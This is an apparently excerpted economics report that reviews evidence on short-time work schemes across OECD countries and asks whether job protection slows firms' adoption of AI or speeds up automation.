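Employment protection makes it more expensive to dismiss workers. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, governments made heavy use of short-time work, which instead makes it cheaper to keep workers on. Hijzen and Venn (2011), in *The Role of Short-Time Work Schemes during the 2008-09 Recession*, count 22 OECD countries that set up a scheme or changed an existing one. In Belgium, Turkey, Italy, Germany and Japan, between 3% and 6% of employees were on short time in 2009.

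If a scheme wastes money or leaves people out in a recession, after which most of the lost work comes back, it will probably do no better when AI takes over work permanently.

### A month on short time in Germany

Suppose a German worker without children earns €3,000 a month, and tax and social contributions always take a third of her pay, leaving her €2,000. Orders fall and the firm cuts her hours by 40%. It pays her only for the hours she works, so she earns €1,800, or €1,200 after deductions. The state then replaces 60% of the €800 she has lost in take-home pay, which is €480. A parent would get 67%.

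The firm normally pays social contributions of about 20% on top of her wage. Under the 2009 rules it also owed contributions on the missing hours, at about 40% of four-fifths of the missing pay, or €384 a month. The state refunded half of this for the first six months and all of it afterwards. Firms that trained their short-time workers got a full refund from the start.

| Per month, first six months | Normal hours | Short time | Dismissed |
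|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's take-home income | €2,000 | €1,680 | €1,200 |
| Firm's labour cost | €3,600 | €2,352 | Nothing, after notice and severance |
| Benefit paid by the state | None | €480 | €1,200 |
| Contributions refunded to the firm | None | €192 | None |

The worker loses 40% of her hours but only 16% of her income, and the firm's labour cost falls by 35%. A firm with five such workers could make the same cut in hours by dismissing two of them. The state would then pay two unemployment benefits of €1,200 instead of five short-time benefits of €480, a total of €2,400 in either case. With short-time work, five people lose 16% of their income instead of two people losing 40%.

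That comparison assumes the firm would otherwise have dismissed two people. If it would have kept all five on full pay until orders recovered, the €2,400 is a windfall, and the firm's costs still fall by €1,248 per worker each month.

Firms have good reason to apply even when few jobs are at risk. In this example, the missing hours cost the firm €192 a month for six months and nothing after that, or €1,152 in total. A firm that expects orders to return gains from the scheme if dismissing a worker and training a replacement would cost more than that.

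Governments try to limit windfalls by setting conditions on short-time work subsidies. Hijzen and Venn report that most countries required firms to prove economic need, and 15 of 24 required an agreement with unions or employees. Denmark, Ireland and Norway subsidised only cuts of at least 40% of normal hours. Each condition saves money but also discourages some firms whose jobs are in danger from applying, so many governments relaxed their rules during the crisis.

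### Jobs saved and jobs never at risk in France

France made firms pay much more of the cost than Germany did. In 2009, a short-time worker in France received 60% of her gross hourly wage for each hour not worked. The state refunded the firm €3.84 an hour if it had up to 250 employees, or €3.33 if it was larger. A small firm whose worker normally earned €15 an hour therefore paid €5.16 for each hour not worked. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021), which used administrative records from the whole country, found that windfalls were large despite this cost to firms.

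The firms that applied for the scheme were the ones in trouble, so it is misleading to judge it by the employment growth of the firms that used it, which was 11% lower than that of other firms in 2009. Cahuc and colleagues instead used differences between the local offices that handled applications. In 2008 approval rates ranged from 45% at one office to 100% at several others. Offices with low approval rates also tended to be slow and to reverse more of their own refusals, so the differences seem to reflect how well each office worked rather than the health of local firms. This let Cahuc and colleagues compare firms whose local industries had suffered similar falls in sales but whose access to the scheme differed.

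They divided firms into five groups according to how far their hours of work were likely to fall in 2009.

| | Worst-hit fifth of firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in hours of work, among users of the scheme | −12% | Up to +2.6% in the least affected fifth |
| Jobs saved for each additional worker enrolled | 0.6 | None detectable |
| Effect on total hours worked | Increase | Decrease, largest in the least affected fifth |
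| Effect on employment by 2011 | Faster growth | None detectable |

In the worst-hit firms, the scheme saved so many jobs that total hours worked went up. In other firms, it cut the hours of people who would have kept their jobs anyway. Cahuc and colleagues estimate that it saved about 11% of jobs across all the firms that used it, with a plausible range of 2% to 19%.

The difference follows from their model, in which a firm keeps a job if it expects the job to be worth more than it costs over time, including after the recession. When revenue collapses, some jobs no longer meet that condition, and the subsidy can make them worth keeping again. When revenue falls only a little, every job is still worth keeping, but some hours of work are barely worth the effort. Once the state pays for hours not worked, the firm and the worker both gain by cutting those hours.

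The same model predicts that firms will use the scheme less when they expect the fall in demand to last, because even with the subsidy they gain little from keeping a job they won't need later. This fits the French firms that used it, whose finances deteriorated sharply in 2009 but were back to their earlier level by 2011. A firm that expects AI to take over someone's work permanently would have little reason to enrol that person unless the subsidy were much more generous.

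In the worst-hit firms, each job saved cost the state €2,700, or 7% of a year's labour costs. If the subsidies paid to all firms are counted, the cost per job saved rises to 45%. This implies that only about a sixth of the money went to firms where it saved jobs.

Cahuc and colleagues still consider short-time work cheaper than a general wage subsidy, which they estimate costs 100% to 200% of a year's labour costs for each job created. A wage subsidy pays for every hour of every eligible worker, while short-time work pays only for the hours that firms cut. The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because the plausible range for short-time work is 25% to 175% and the wage subsidy figures depend on assumptions about how strongly employers respond to labour costs.

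They suggest two ways to reduce windfalls. The state could start paying only after a worker has lost a substantial number of hours, since small cuts rarely mean that the job is in danger. It could also charge higher contributions to firms that use the scheme often, which economists call experience rating.

### Dismissals avoided in Switzerland

The Swiss results are more favourable. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, compared establishments that cantonal employment offices approved for short-time work with establishments they refused. Cantons judged similar cases differently, so the refused establishments are a reasonable guide to what would have happened to the approved ones without support.

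The scheme supported 7,857 establishments in 2009. Kopp and Siegenthaler estimate that without it these establishments would have dismissed another 20,600 people into unemployment by 2012, or two to three people per establishment. Most of those dismissals would have come within a few quarters, and more than a third of those dismissed would have become long-term unemployed. The scheme therefore prevented dismissals rather than postponing them, and the savings on unemployment benefit may have covered its cost.

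Short-time work may have done better in Switzerland because Swiss firms can dismiss people fairly easily, so a recession endangers more jobs that a subsidy could save. In France, dismissal costs already protected many permanent employees, so the state was partly paying firms to keep workers they had reason to keep anyway. Two national studies with different methods can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, a country with strict dismissal law gains less from adding short-time work.

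The 20,600 figure also counts only dismissals, so it does not subtract the people the supported firms might otherwise have hired. The French estimate of 0.6 jobs per enrolled worker does include lost hiring, because it measures each firm's total employment.

### Estimates for other countries

Hijzen and Venn used data from 19 countries between 2003 and the third quarter of 2009. Sixteen of these countries had a short-time work scheme during the crisis. They measured how much employment fell for a given fall in output, and tested whether it fell less during the crisis in countries with more workers on short time. They compared each country during the crisis with the same country in earlier years, which removes the effect of laws and habits that stayed the same.

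The next table gives the average of their three main estimates for selected countries. The last column shows the total hours that the schemes subsidised in 2009, converted into full-time jobs. This is roughly the number of jobs the schemes would have saved if there had been no windfall.

| Country | Permanent jobs saved by autumn 2009 | Full-time jobs equal to the subsidised hours |
|---|---|---|
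| Japan | 416,000 | 398,000 |
| Germany | 234,000 | 294,000 |
| Italy | 184,000 | 441,000 |
| Spain | 55,000 | 155,000 |
| Belgium | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Finland | 25,000 | 32,000 |
| France | 15,000 | 43,000 |

In the 11 countries with enough data, short-time work schemes saved about 980,000 jobs while subsidising the equivalent of almost 1.5 million. Hijzen and Venn conclude that over a third of the money went to jobs that would have survived without it.

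These estimates are much rougher than they look. They imply, for example, that Japan's scheme saved more jobs than it paid for. For Germany, they range from 41,000 to 279,000 jobs saved, depending on how Hijzen and Venn measure the use of short-time work. The lower estimates use industry-level data, which should better separate the effect of short-time work from that of other national institutions that also favour shorter hours over dismissals. By those estimates, the German scheme saved at most 135,000 jobs, and more than half of the money went to jobs that would have survived without it.

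The table is also a poor guide to which country had the best scheme. Hijzen and Venn estimate a single average effect and apply it to each country's fall in output and use of short-time work. A badly designed scheme with many participants would therefore seem to save more jobs than a well-designed one with few. They left out Ireland, whose recession was so severe that including it made the results unstable.

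The benefit may also have been short-lived. Hijzen and Martin (2013), in *The Role of Short-Time Working Schemes During the Global Financial Crisis*, found that continued use of the schemes during the recovery may have slowed job growth. By the end of 2010, the net effect on employment was negligible, and possibly negative. Their result is consistent with the Swiss one only if timing explains the difference. A scheme can permanently prevent dismissals at the firms it supports and still hold back employment elsewhere by keeping workers from moving to growing firms.

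### Germany's other ways of keeping jobs

German output fell more than American output in the recession, yet Germany lost few jobs. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, told parliament that only short-time work had prevented larger losses. But IZA World of Labor's *Short-time work compensation schemes and employment* points out that low unemployment in Germany, Japan and Italy, which all used short-time work, does not prove that the schemes were responsible.

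Burda and Hunt (2011), in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*, give more weight to other causes. German employers had hired unusually few people in the preceding boom, partly because they doubted it would last. This shortfall is equivalent to about 40% of the job losses Germany seemed to avoid. Wage restraint before the crisis had made workers cheaper to keep, which may account for another 20%.

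Working-time accounts also helped. They let employees bank extra hours when the firm is busy and take them later as paid time off. Someone with 100 hours in credit can stay at home for two and a half weeks on full pay, and the firm loses nothing because they have already worked those hours. A firm that dismisses this person has to settle the balance straight away, so it has a reason to use up the hours first. Burda and Hunt find that firms ran down these accounts where in earlier recessions they would have relied on short-time work. The total cut in hours per worker was about what Burda and Hunt would expect in a recession that severe.

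Germany's record is therefore weaker evidence for short-time work than is often assumed. Part of that record reflects employers' earlier failure to create jobs, which hurt the people they would have hired.

Few workers used the free time to retrain, although German firms saved money if their workers did. Hijzen and Venn estimate that about 10% of short-time workers took part in training in Germany and Italy, and between 10% and 25% in Austria and Japan. Most of these workers expected to return to the same job, so they had little need for new skills, and it is hard to fit a course around shifts that change from week to week. People whose jobs were disappearing would have more reason to train. Even so, the low participation suggests that extra time in a job does not lead to retraining by itself.

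### Who was left out

Short-time work mostly protected permanent employees. Hijzen and Venn find that each 1% fall in output during the crisis reduced permanent employment by about 0.27% in countries without a scheme, and by about 0.16% in a typical country with one. Temporary employment fell by about 1% in both cases.

Suppose a country has 750 permanent and 250 temporary employees, and output falls by 10%. These estimates imply the following losses.

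| | Without short-time work | With short-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs lost | 20 | 12 |
| Temporary jobs lost | 26 | 26 |
| Temporary workers' share of the losses | Just over half | About two-thirds |

The scheme reduces the total loss from 46 jobs to 38, but temporary workers bear a larger share of that loss. They are no worse off in absolute terms, unless the permanent workers whose jobs the scheme saved hold posts that temporary workers might have moved into later.

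Some countries' short-time work schemes excluded temporary workers, for example because they had not paid social contributions for long enough. France, Germany and Japan relaxed such conditions during the crisis. But even where temporary workers qualified, employers had little reason to bear the cost and paperwork of enrolling them when they could let the contracts expire. In France, the firms that used the scheme already had fewer temporary workers than other firms. The Dutch government designed its scheme for specialised workers, according to *Short-time work* (Pavlopoulos and Chkalova, 2022).

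Firms on the scheme may also have cut temporary jobs and hiring to make room for the people they kept. In the worst-hit French firms, enrolling ten more workers raised employment by only six. Cahuc and colleagues attribute the difference to lower hiring and to temporary contracts that firms did not renew or make permanent.

This explanation is plausible but goes beyond their data, which cover establishments and do not identify individual workers. It assumes that all ten enrolled workers would otherwise have lost their jobs. If two would have kept their jobs anyway, those two are windfall, and only two other people missed out on work. Hijzen and Venn found no sign that short-time work increased the loss of temporary jobs, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase.

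### Spain, where temporary workers took most of the losses

Spain shows how little short-time work can do when firms have a cheaper way to cut jobs. According to Hijzen and Venn, the hours subsidised in 2009 were equivalent to 1.26% of employees in Spain and 1.28% in Germany. The Spanish figure relies on some imputed data, and Spanish firms tended to suspend people entirely instead of shortening their week. But the subsidy was no less generous to employers than Germany's, because Spanish firms paid nothing for the hours not worked. Yet Spain's unemployment rate rose from about 8% before the crisis to 19% by the end of 2009.

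Temporary workers in Spain held less than a third of employee jobs in 2008 but bore roughly nine-tenths of the net job loss between 2008 and 2009. In the country's labour force survey, the number of employees fell by about 6% over that period, while the share on temporary contracts dropped from about 29% to 25%. For every 100 employees in 2008, that is a net loss of six jobs, between five and six of them temporary.

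The size of the temporary workforce probably increased total job losses as well. *Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession* (Bentolila, Cahuc, Dolado and Le Barbanchon, 2012) compares Spain with France. Unemployment started at about 8% in both countries but rose by only two percentage points in France. Spain had a wider gap in dismissal costs between permanent and temporary staff, and its firms could use temporary contracts more freely. Using a model of both labour markets, the paper estimates that Spain would have avoided about 45% of its rise in unemployment if it had adopted French rules before the crisis, so unemployment would have reached about 14% instead of 19%.

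The 45% comes from a simulation, so it depends on how well the model represents firms' decisions, but the wider evidence is consistent with it. Hijzen and Venn find that temporary employment responds more strongly to output in countries with stricter dismissal law. Each additional point on the OECD strictness index adds about 0.35% to the loss of temporary jobs for each 1% fall in output, but this result is only weakly significant.

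More than half of the rise in Spanish unemployment would have happened even under French rules. Spain's housing boom had collapsed, and many of the lost jobs were in construction. Export orders for German manufacturers soon recovered, but demand for Spanish construction stayed low for years. Short-time work would have been of limited use to Spanish construction workers even if they had held permanent contracts.

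Spain relied on short-time work far more in the 2020 pandemic, and with better results. At the scheme's peak, one in four employees was on it. Without it, unemployment would have been at least four percentage points higher on average over the following 18 months, according to an OECD finding reported in TUAC's *Spain job retention in Covid supported by OECD*. Governments had also learned from the earlier crisis. The OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 crisis* notes that they increasingly opened these schemes to temporary workers, and in some cases to agency staff and the self-employed.

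Wider coverage is a plausible reason for the improvement, but demand also came back much sooner. Unlike Spanish construction firms after 2008, most shops and hotels that closed in 2020 had customers again within two years.

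## Short-time work when the jobs do not come back

Italian firms expected the slump of 2008–09 to be temporary, but the European debt crisis prolonged it. In 2013 almost 5% of the workforce was on short-time work, at a cost of about 0.5% of GDP. In *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2022) used Italian social security records to measure the subsidy's effects when demand stays low, as it would for work that AI takes over permanently.

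### How Italy decided which firms could apply

Researchers studied the part of the Italian scheme meant for serious crises. It replaced about 80% of the pay workers lost, up to a cap of €1,065 a month in 2009, and the firm paid a fee of only 3% to 4.5% of that benefit. The authorities approved 99.99% of applications. A firm in crisis could receive support for 12 months, and nearly all the firms that used the scheme took the full 12 months.

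To qualify, a firm normally needed more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees over the previous six months. It also needed an eligible administrative code, which the social security office had assigned when the firm registered, under rules dating from the 1970s. Some firms that install electrical machinery, for example, could not apply because their code differed from that of their eligible competitors.

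Italy's stricter dismissal law also started above 15 employees, so simply comparing firms on either side of that line would mix the effects of two policies. Giupponi and Landais therefore measured the difference in outcomes between larger and smaller firms with an eligible code, then subtracted the same difference among firms in the same industry without one. Dismissal law affects both differences, so the subtraction should remove its effect. Eligibility raised a firm's chance of using the scheme by only about five percentage points, so a small gap between eligible firms and the rest implies a large effect on those that took part.

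In firms that used the scheme, hours per employee were 40% lower than they would otherwise have been, and headcount was 45% higher, mainly because fewer people left. For example, a firm that would have shrunk to 20 full-time employees would instead keep 29, each working about 24 hours a week rather than 40, for a total of about 700 hours a week rather than 800. The extra jobs were all permanent, while the number of temporary workers fell by about 31%.

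### What happened when support ended

The effect on headcount disappeared when the support ended. In estimates that follow firms year by year, headcount was about 22% higher in the year of support and close to normal a year later. The estimates for later years are imprecise, but none points to a lasting gain.

People on the scheme worked about 25% fewer hours but lost only 18% of their income. Two years later, their income was 30–35% below its original level. By then they were only slightly better off than similar workers whom other firms had dismissed at the start.

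Firms that applied were in unusual trouble, so this comparison could make the scheme look worse than it was. Giupponi and Landais partly avoid this problem by comparing permanent and temporary staff within the same firm, since firms mostly enrolled the permanent ones. Permanent staff were more likely to have a job while the support lasted, but this advantage also disappeared after it ended.

The scheme worked better for productive firms, but few of them applied. Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use it as those in the most productive quarter. A 1% cut in hours per worker raised headcount by only 0.04% in the least productive firms and by roughly 4% in the most productive, though the second estimate is imprecise. Three years later, workers on the scheme at unproductive firms had done no better than dismissed workers from similar firms,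 while those at productive firms had clearly done better.

The low fee probably explains much of this pattern. A firm with hopeless prospects paid so little that it lost almost nothing by applying.

### Workers whom other firms could not hire

People on short-time work are less likely to look for another job, so growing firms nearby may find it harder to recruit. Giupponi and Landais tested this across more than 600 local labour markets. Because of the old codes, some markets had more workers in eligible firms before the crisis, so they had more people on short-time work during it.

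Where the share of workers on short-time work was one percentage point higher, employment in ineligible firms was 0.94% lower, mostly because those firms hired fewer people. Local productivity was about 2% lower. Neither outcome was related to eligibility in the years before the crisis, which makes it more likely that the scheme caused these differences.

The size of the effect on hiring is less certain. Giupponi and Landais also calculate that each job saved in a supported firm reduced employment in other firms by only 0.03 jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.94% estimate. In a town of 1,000 workers, half of them in ineligible firms, if ten more people went on short-time work, those firms would lose about five jobs by the 0.94% estimate and well under one by the 0.03 estimate.

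They also modelled the whole Italian labour market. Without the scheme, unemployment in the model would have been 1.8 percentage points higher during the recession, and productivity about 2% higher. These estimates suggest that the scheme spread work and income more widely, with many people on short hours, but probably didn't raise total output, because lower productivity roughly offset the higher employment.

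In *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, Cooper, Meyer and Schott use a different model and reach a similar conclusion about 2009 and 2010. Short-time work could hold unemployment down, but it caused significant output losses because firms filled fewer vacancies.

### When the subsidy is worth its cost

Firms on short-time work cut more hours than they otherwise would, which costs the state tax revenue. Giupponi and Landais estimate that each €1 of benefit costs the public €1.38 in total. Their condition for the policy to raise welfare amounts to this, for each €1 paid:

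value of the income to the worker + gain from saving viable jobs − loss from keeping workers out of better jobs > €1.38

Unemployment benefit typically costs between €1.50 and €2.50 per €1 paid, so short-time work, at €1.38, compares well as insurance. Its cost is low partly because people who keep their jobs don't claim unemployment benefit. If they lose those jobs a year later, the state has only postponed that expense, so short-time work probably costs more than €1.38 in a lasting slump.

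The second term depends on why firms would cut jobs that are worth keeping. A firm may run out of cash before demand recovers, or it may fail to agree on lower pay or shorter hours with its staff. Italian firms faced both problems. Short-time work support raised the chance of surviving another year by about 17% in firms with little cash, and had no clear effect on survival in other firms.

When the shock persists, fewer jobs are viable and the loss from keeping workers from moving to other jobs grows. Giupponi and Landais conclude that governments should aim the subsidy at productive firms that are short of cash. Giupponi suggests making firms pay part of the cost so that more suitable firms apply, according to Bocconi University. Italy moved in that direction in 2015 by raising the fee for firms that claimed more hours.

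### Germany's 24-month limit

German firms can normally claim short-time pay for up to 12 months. The government doubled this limit at the start of 2025, and the ordinance now in force, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), keeps it at 24 months until 31 December 2026. The DGB, Germany's trade union federation, supported the extension because it helps firms plan and keep skilled staff. But in *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025), the BDA, the employers' federation, warns that short-time pay cannot solve structural problems and that the unemployment insurance fund, which pays for it, has used up its reserves.

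Researchers at the federal employment agency's Institute for Employment Research opposed the extension outright. Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, attribute the weakness of German industry largely to Chinese competition and high energy costs, and don't expect either to ease quickly. The institute forecast that industry would lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and another 74,000 in 2026. The researchers argue that longer support may keep people in firms that can't survive while employers elsewhere are short of skilled staff.

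Their evidence comes from an earlier extension. In December 2012, Germany unexpectedly raised the limit from six months to 12. Firms that had started short-time work in June or later got the extra months, while those that had started just before June did not. Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, compared workers in the two groups. (Wolter is an author of both papers.)

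After a year, the share without a job was 0.3 percentage points lower among workers whose firms got the extension. The margin of error runs from about 2.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the extension may have saved a modest number of jobs. Pay differed more clearly, growing by up to 5.9 points more over four years in firms with the longer support. Firms without it seem to have kept their staff by holding wages down, so the extension worked mainly as a wage subsidy.

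This result may not hold in the present slump. The German economy recovered quickly after 2012, so few jobs may have needed saving. German firms also have more freedom to adjust pay than Italian ones, which could explain why the Italian scheme saved jobs in the short run and the German extension did not.

Brinkmann and colleagues also studied firms that used up their full entitlement, about 6% of users between 2009 and 2018. When the subsidy ended, more of their workers left, but most went straight to another employer. Few became unemployed, even where local unemployment was high. These workers could apparently find other jobs, and the subsidy had delayed their move. If AI reduced hiring across many occupations, fewer of them would find another job.

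Governments tend to extend support when it is least likely to save jobs for good. Switzerland raised its limit on short-time work benefits from 12 months to 18, and the government could renew the increase only if official forecasts showed no recovery in the following 12 months, according to the official notice *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025). The government renewed it until July 2026. The rule makes sense as income support for people who would struggle to find other work, but it extends job support in the kind of slump in which Italy's scheme had no lasting effect.

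### How many people train

A longer period of short-time work would be easier to defend if workers used it to learn something. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of German short-time workers and 10% of firms on the scheme used the time for training, according to surveys that Fitzenberger and colleagues cite. Participation was also low in the 2009 recession.

Lack of time is not the main obstacle to training. Italian workers on the scheme lost a little over 35% of their usual hours for about a year. That is some 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time study. Subsidizing training doesn't seem to be enough. From early 2022 to mid-2024, Germany refunded part of the social contributions of firms that trained their short-time workers, but few firms used the refund.

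Firms have little reason to train people whose jobs are not coming back, because the next employer gets the benefit of their new skills. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), accepted the 24-month limit but wanted firms to use the time more for training. Fitzenberger and colleagues would go further and require training for support lasting more than about six months.

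### Schemes for structural change

Some countries have separate schemes for work that is disappearing.

| Scheme | Maximum duration | Pay for lost hours | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, firms in reorganisation (rules before 2015) | 24 months | About 80% of lost pay, up to a cap | No duty |
| Spain, sectoral RED Mechanism | One year, plus two extensions of six months | 70% of previous pay, up to a cap | Firm must submit a retraining plan |
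| Germany, transfer short-time pay | 12 months | 60% of lost take-home pay, 67% for parents | Employer must offer it to workers who need it |
| Germany, Qualifizierungsgeld (training allowance) | Length of the course | 60% of lost take-home pay, 67% for parents | A course of more than 120 hours |

Italy's version was the least demanding. Firms had to submit a recovery plan, but they could still dismiss people, and workers did not have to train or look for another job. Reorganisation accounted for 18% of the hours the state authorised under the crisis scheme between 2010 and 2014.

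In Spain, a commission first assesses whether an industry faces permanent structural change, and the cabinet then decides whether to open a short-time work scheme to it. Firms in that industry can apply to shorten hours or suspend contracts, but must include a retraining plan, according to Conesa Legal, a Spanish law firm. The government opened the scheme to carmakers and their suppliers in December 2024. SEPE, the Spanish employment service, says people already on unemployment benefit can switch to the scheme's payments and keep their unused benefit for later.

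Opening the scheme one industry at a time suits job losses in car manufacturing better than it would suit those caused by AI. An AI system that handles invoices affects accounts departments in every industry, yet none of those industries may appear to be in structural decline. A trigger based on occupations would fit better but would be harder for officials to check.

In Germany, workers whose jobs are ending can leave their employer straight away and join a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while helping them look for work. This softens the loss but doesn't slow automation, since the firm can automate their work immediately. Under Qualifizierungsgeld, workers instead stay with their employer. The state replaces part of their pay while they retrain, and the firm pays for the course. The allowance is available when structural change means at least a fifth of the staff need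 new skills, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. It could help a firm with 30 surplus staff retrain ten of them for different jobs there, but it does little for the remaining 20, for whom the firm has no work.

How well such conditions work is unknown. Fitzenberger and colleagues point out that during the pandemic Spain combined short-time work with training and with incentives to change employer more successfully than Germany did, but that there is no sound evidence yet on what the Spanish rules achieved.

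A German proposal from July 2026 would make changing jobs less risky by letting people try out a new job without first resigning from the old one, according to dpa-AFX's *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (2026). People who now stay to keep their job protection might then leave, so shrinking firms would lose staff faster without forcing anyone out.

### Using short-time work for AI displacement

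The legal rules for ordinary short-time work are poorly suited to jobs that AI has taken over. To claim beyond 12 months, a German firm must explain why the loss of work is still temporary, as Regensburger Nachrichten reported when the time limit rose. A firm would fail this test if it told the employment agency that AI had permanently taken over the work. To get the money, the firm would have to blame weak demand, and officials would struggle to disprove this.

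The economic case for short-time work is also weaker when AI replaces staff. In Italy, support helped firms that were short of cash the most, whereas a firm that replaces staff with AI is usually saving money. If the AI is much cheaper than the worker, there may also be no viable job to preserve.

Short-time work would also do little to shorten the queue for retraining. If everyone displaced by AI first spent 12 months on the scheme, they would join the queue a year later, but just as many would join in the peak year. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement peaks at 8.8% of the workforce a year. If 5% of those workers trained and found new jobs during their 12 months, the peak would fall to about 8.4%, still far above the slow path's 2.6%. The delay would help more if the government used the year to add training places.

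The subsidy makes more sense while a firm is still finding out whether the AI works. In the earlier example, a worker costs $60,000 a year, dismissal costs $60,000 and the AI system costs $40,000 a year. If the firm thinks the AI has a 10% chance of failing, dismissing the worker now costs it a net $40,000, and waiting a year costs $45,000 on average. A subsidy of just over $5,000 would persuade it to wait, and short-time work could provide this if the AI took over part of the worker's hours during the trial. The firm would find that it still needed the worker in one case in ten, so each job saved would cost about $50,000 in subsidies. The total cost would be higher, because firms that see more than a 20% chance of failure would wait anyway and could claim the same subsidy.

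## Whether job protection slows AI adoption or encourages automation

Job protection might also delay displacement at an earlier stage, by making firms slower to adopt AI. Or it might speed up displacement, because when staff are expensive to dismiss, firms have a reason to employ fewer people and use more machines.

Dismissal costs can slow the automation of occupied posts and speed up the automation of vacant ones, even in the same firm. In the earlier example, the worker costs $60,000 a year and would cost another $60,000 to dismiss, so the firm switches to AI only once it costs less than $49,200 a year. If the worker resigns before then and the firm expects AI to take over the job in five years, the prospect of paying to dismiss a successor adds about 8% to the cost of hiring one. The firm would then choose AI for the vacant post at any price below about $65,000 a year.

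### AI use under strict and lenient dismissal law

Firms are less likely to use AI in countries with stricter dismissal law, according to *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026). Canton, an economist at the European Commission, combined a 2025 survey of almost 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond with the OECD's 0–6 score for how strictly countries regulate collective dismissals. The comparison controls for productivity, industry, firm size, exports and the availability of skilled staff. Canton's summary in a Dutch economics journal, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), reports the main estimates, which are based on 12,096 firms.

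| Difference in the chance that a firm uses the technology | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law one point stricter | −9.5 points | −1.9 points, not statistically significant | −9.9 points |
| Firm is a start-up | +17.1 points | +9.8 points | +9.3 points |
| Firm is growing fast | +3.2 points | +2.5 points | +2.2 points |

Canton explains the contrast between AI and cloud computing by how much reorganisation each requires. A firm can move its files to another company's servers without changing anyone's job, whereas AI often means redistributing tasks, retraining people or cutting posts. But this doesn't explain why the shortfall under strict law is almost the same for digital security as for AI, since better defences against hackers rarely require a firm to restructure its workforce. Restructuring costs could explain about 7.6 of the 9.5 points if cloud computing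 is the right benchmark, but none if digital security is, in which case some other difference between countries is responsible.

The pattern by firm size supports Canton's explanation better. AI use rises with firm size, but less steeply where dismissal law is strict, so the gap in AI use between countries is widest among large established firms. Those firms are the most likely to have to make mass dismissals if they reorganise. Start-ups use AI much more than other firms, but that may be because new firms everywhere are keener on new technology, rather than because they escape the effect of the law.

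In Canton's model, firms differ in productivity, and each adopts a new technology only if the gain covers the cost of restructuring. Canton puts that cost in the Netherlands at about 2.6 years' pay per affected worker, far above the few months of notice and severance the law typically requires. Suppose AI would raise a firm's output by 5%, but the firm has to restructure a tenth of its jobs, and average pay is $60,000. At the Dutch cost, restructuring comes to $15,600 per employee when spread across the whole firm. A firm that produces $200,000 per employee a year recovers this in about 19 months, while one that produces $80,000 needs almost four years. If restructuring cost only half a year's pay per affected worker, the less productive firm would recover it in nine months.

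In the model, strict job protection raises the productivity a firm needs before AI is worth adopting. If restructuring costs also rise with firm size, even very productive large firms may hold back. But the model doesn't imply that every delay saves jobs, because some firms that adopt AI expand and hire more people.

Even at face value, the association implies a fairly short delay. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that 13.5% of EU firms used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At that pace, a country would make up 9.5 percentage points in about a year and a half. The delay would be longer between countries whose job protection scores differ by two or three points. However, a firm with a single chatbot subscription counts as an AI user, so we can't tell from these figures how many jobs the delay affects.

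### What comparisons between countries can show

Canton's sample contains thousands of firms but only one score per country, so the estimate for dismissal law rests on a few dozen countries at most. Those countries also differ in other ways that affect AI use. For example, the English-speaking countries all have fairly lenient dismissal law, and Liu and Wang, whom Henseke cites, found more use of generative AI in countries with greater English fluency and better digital infrastructure. Some of the apparent effect of lenient law could come from English fluency or digital infrastructure.

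*Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) for The Productivity Institute, deals with this problem by comparing industries within countries. The researchers used data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025 to test whether strict law is associated with lower AI use particularly in industries with high staff turnover, where rules on hiring and dismissal should matter most. This comparison removes the influence of national characteristics that affect all industries equally, such as language.

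They do find that AI use is about half a standard deviation lower when the combination of strict labour law and high turnover is one standard deviation greater. The result is similar for the share of firms that use at least three kinds of AI, and it holds when they drop countries one at a time. But they find no clear effect on the share of firms that use no AI at all. This suggests that strict law limits how widely firms use AI more than whether they try it, which makes sense if a trial requires no dismissals.

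This is better evidence than a simple ranking of countries, but it measures only differences between industries, so it would miss a slowdown that strict law caused equally in every industry. High-turnover industries in strict countries may also lag for reasons unrelated to dismissal law. And the law didn't prevent rapid growth in AI use. The average share of firms using at least three kinds of AI rose from about 3% to 15% in four years.

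Henseke's study offers no direct evidence either way, because dismissal law is not among the six national characteristics it tests. It uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in suitable occupations were more likely to use AI in countries where more people used computers and received workplace training. Henseke warns against reading too much into these results because they cover only 35 countries.

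Job protection could instead help AI spread by raising skills, since firms have more reason to train people who are likely to stay. Henseke also finds that, within countries, employees with more say in how their organisation works are more likely to use AI where their occupation has potential uses for it. Secure workers might accept AI more readily if they can influence how their employer uses it.

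A reform that changed dismissal law for some firms but not others would provide a better test, but none of these three studies uses one. They therefore support only the claim that strict law probably slows the reorganisation of large firms around AI, and nobody has established by how much.

### What happened with industrial robots

The evidence on robots goes back further than the evidence on AI, and it shows signs of both effects. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) covers 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Overall, industries adopted fewer robots where the law protected workers more strongly against dismissal, but this link was weaker in industries that used more capital.

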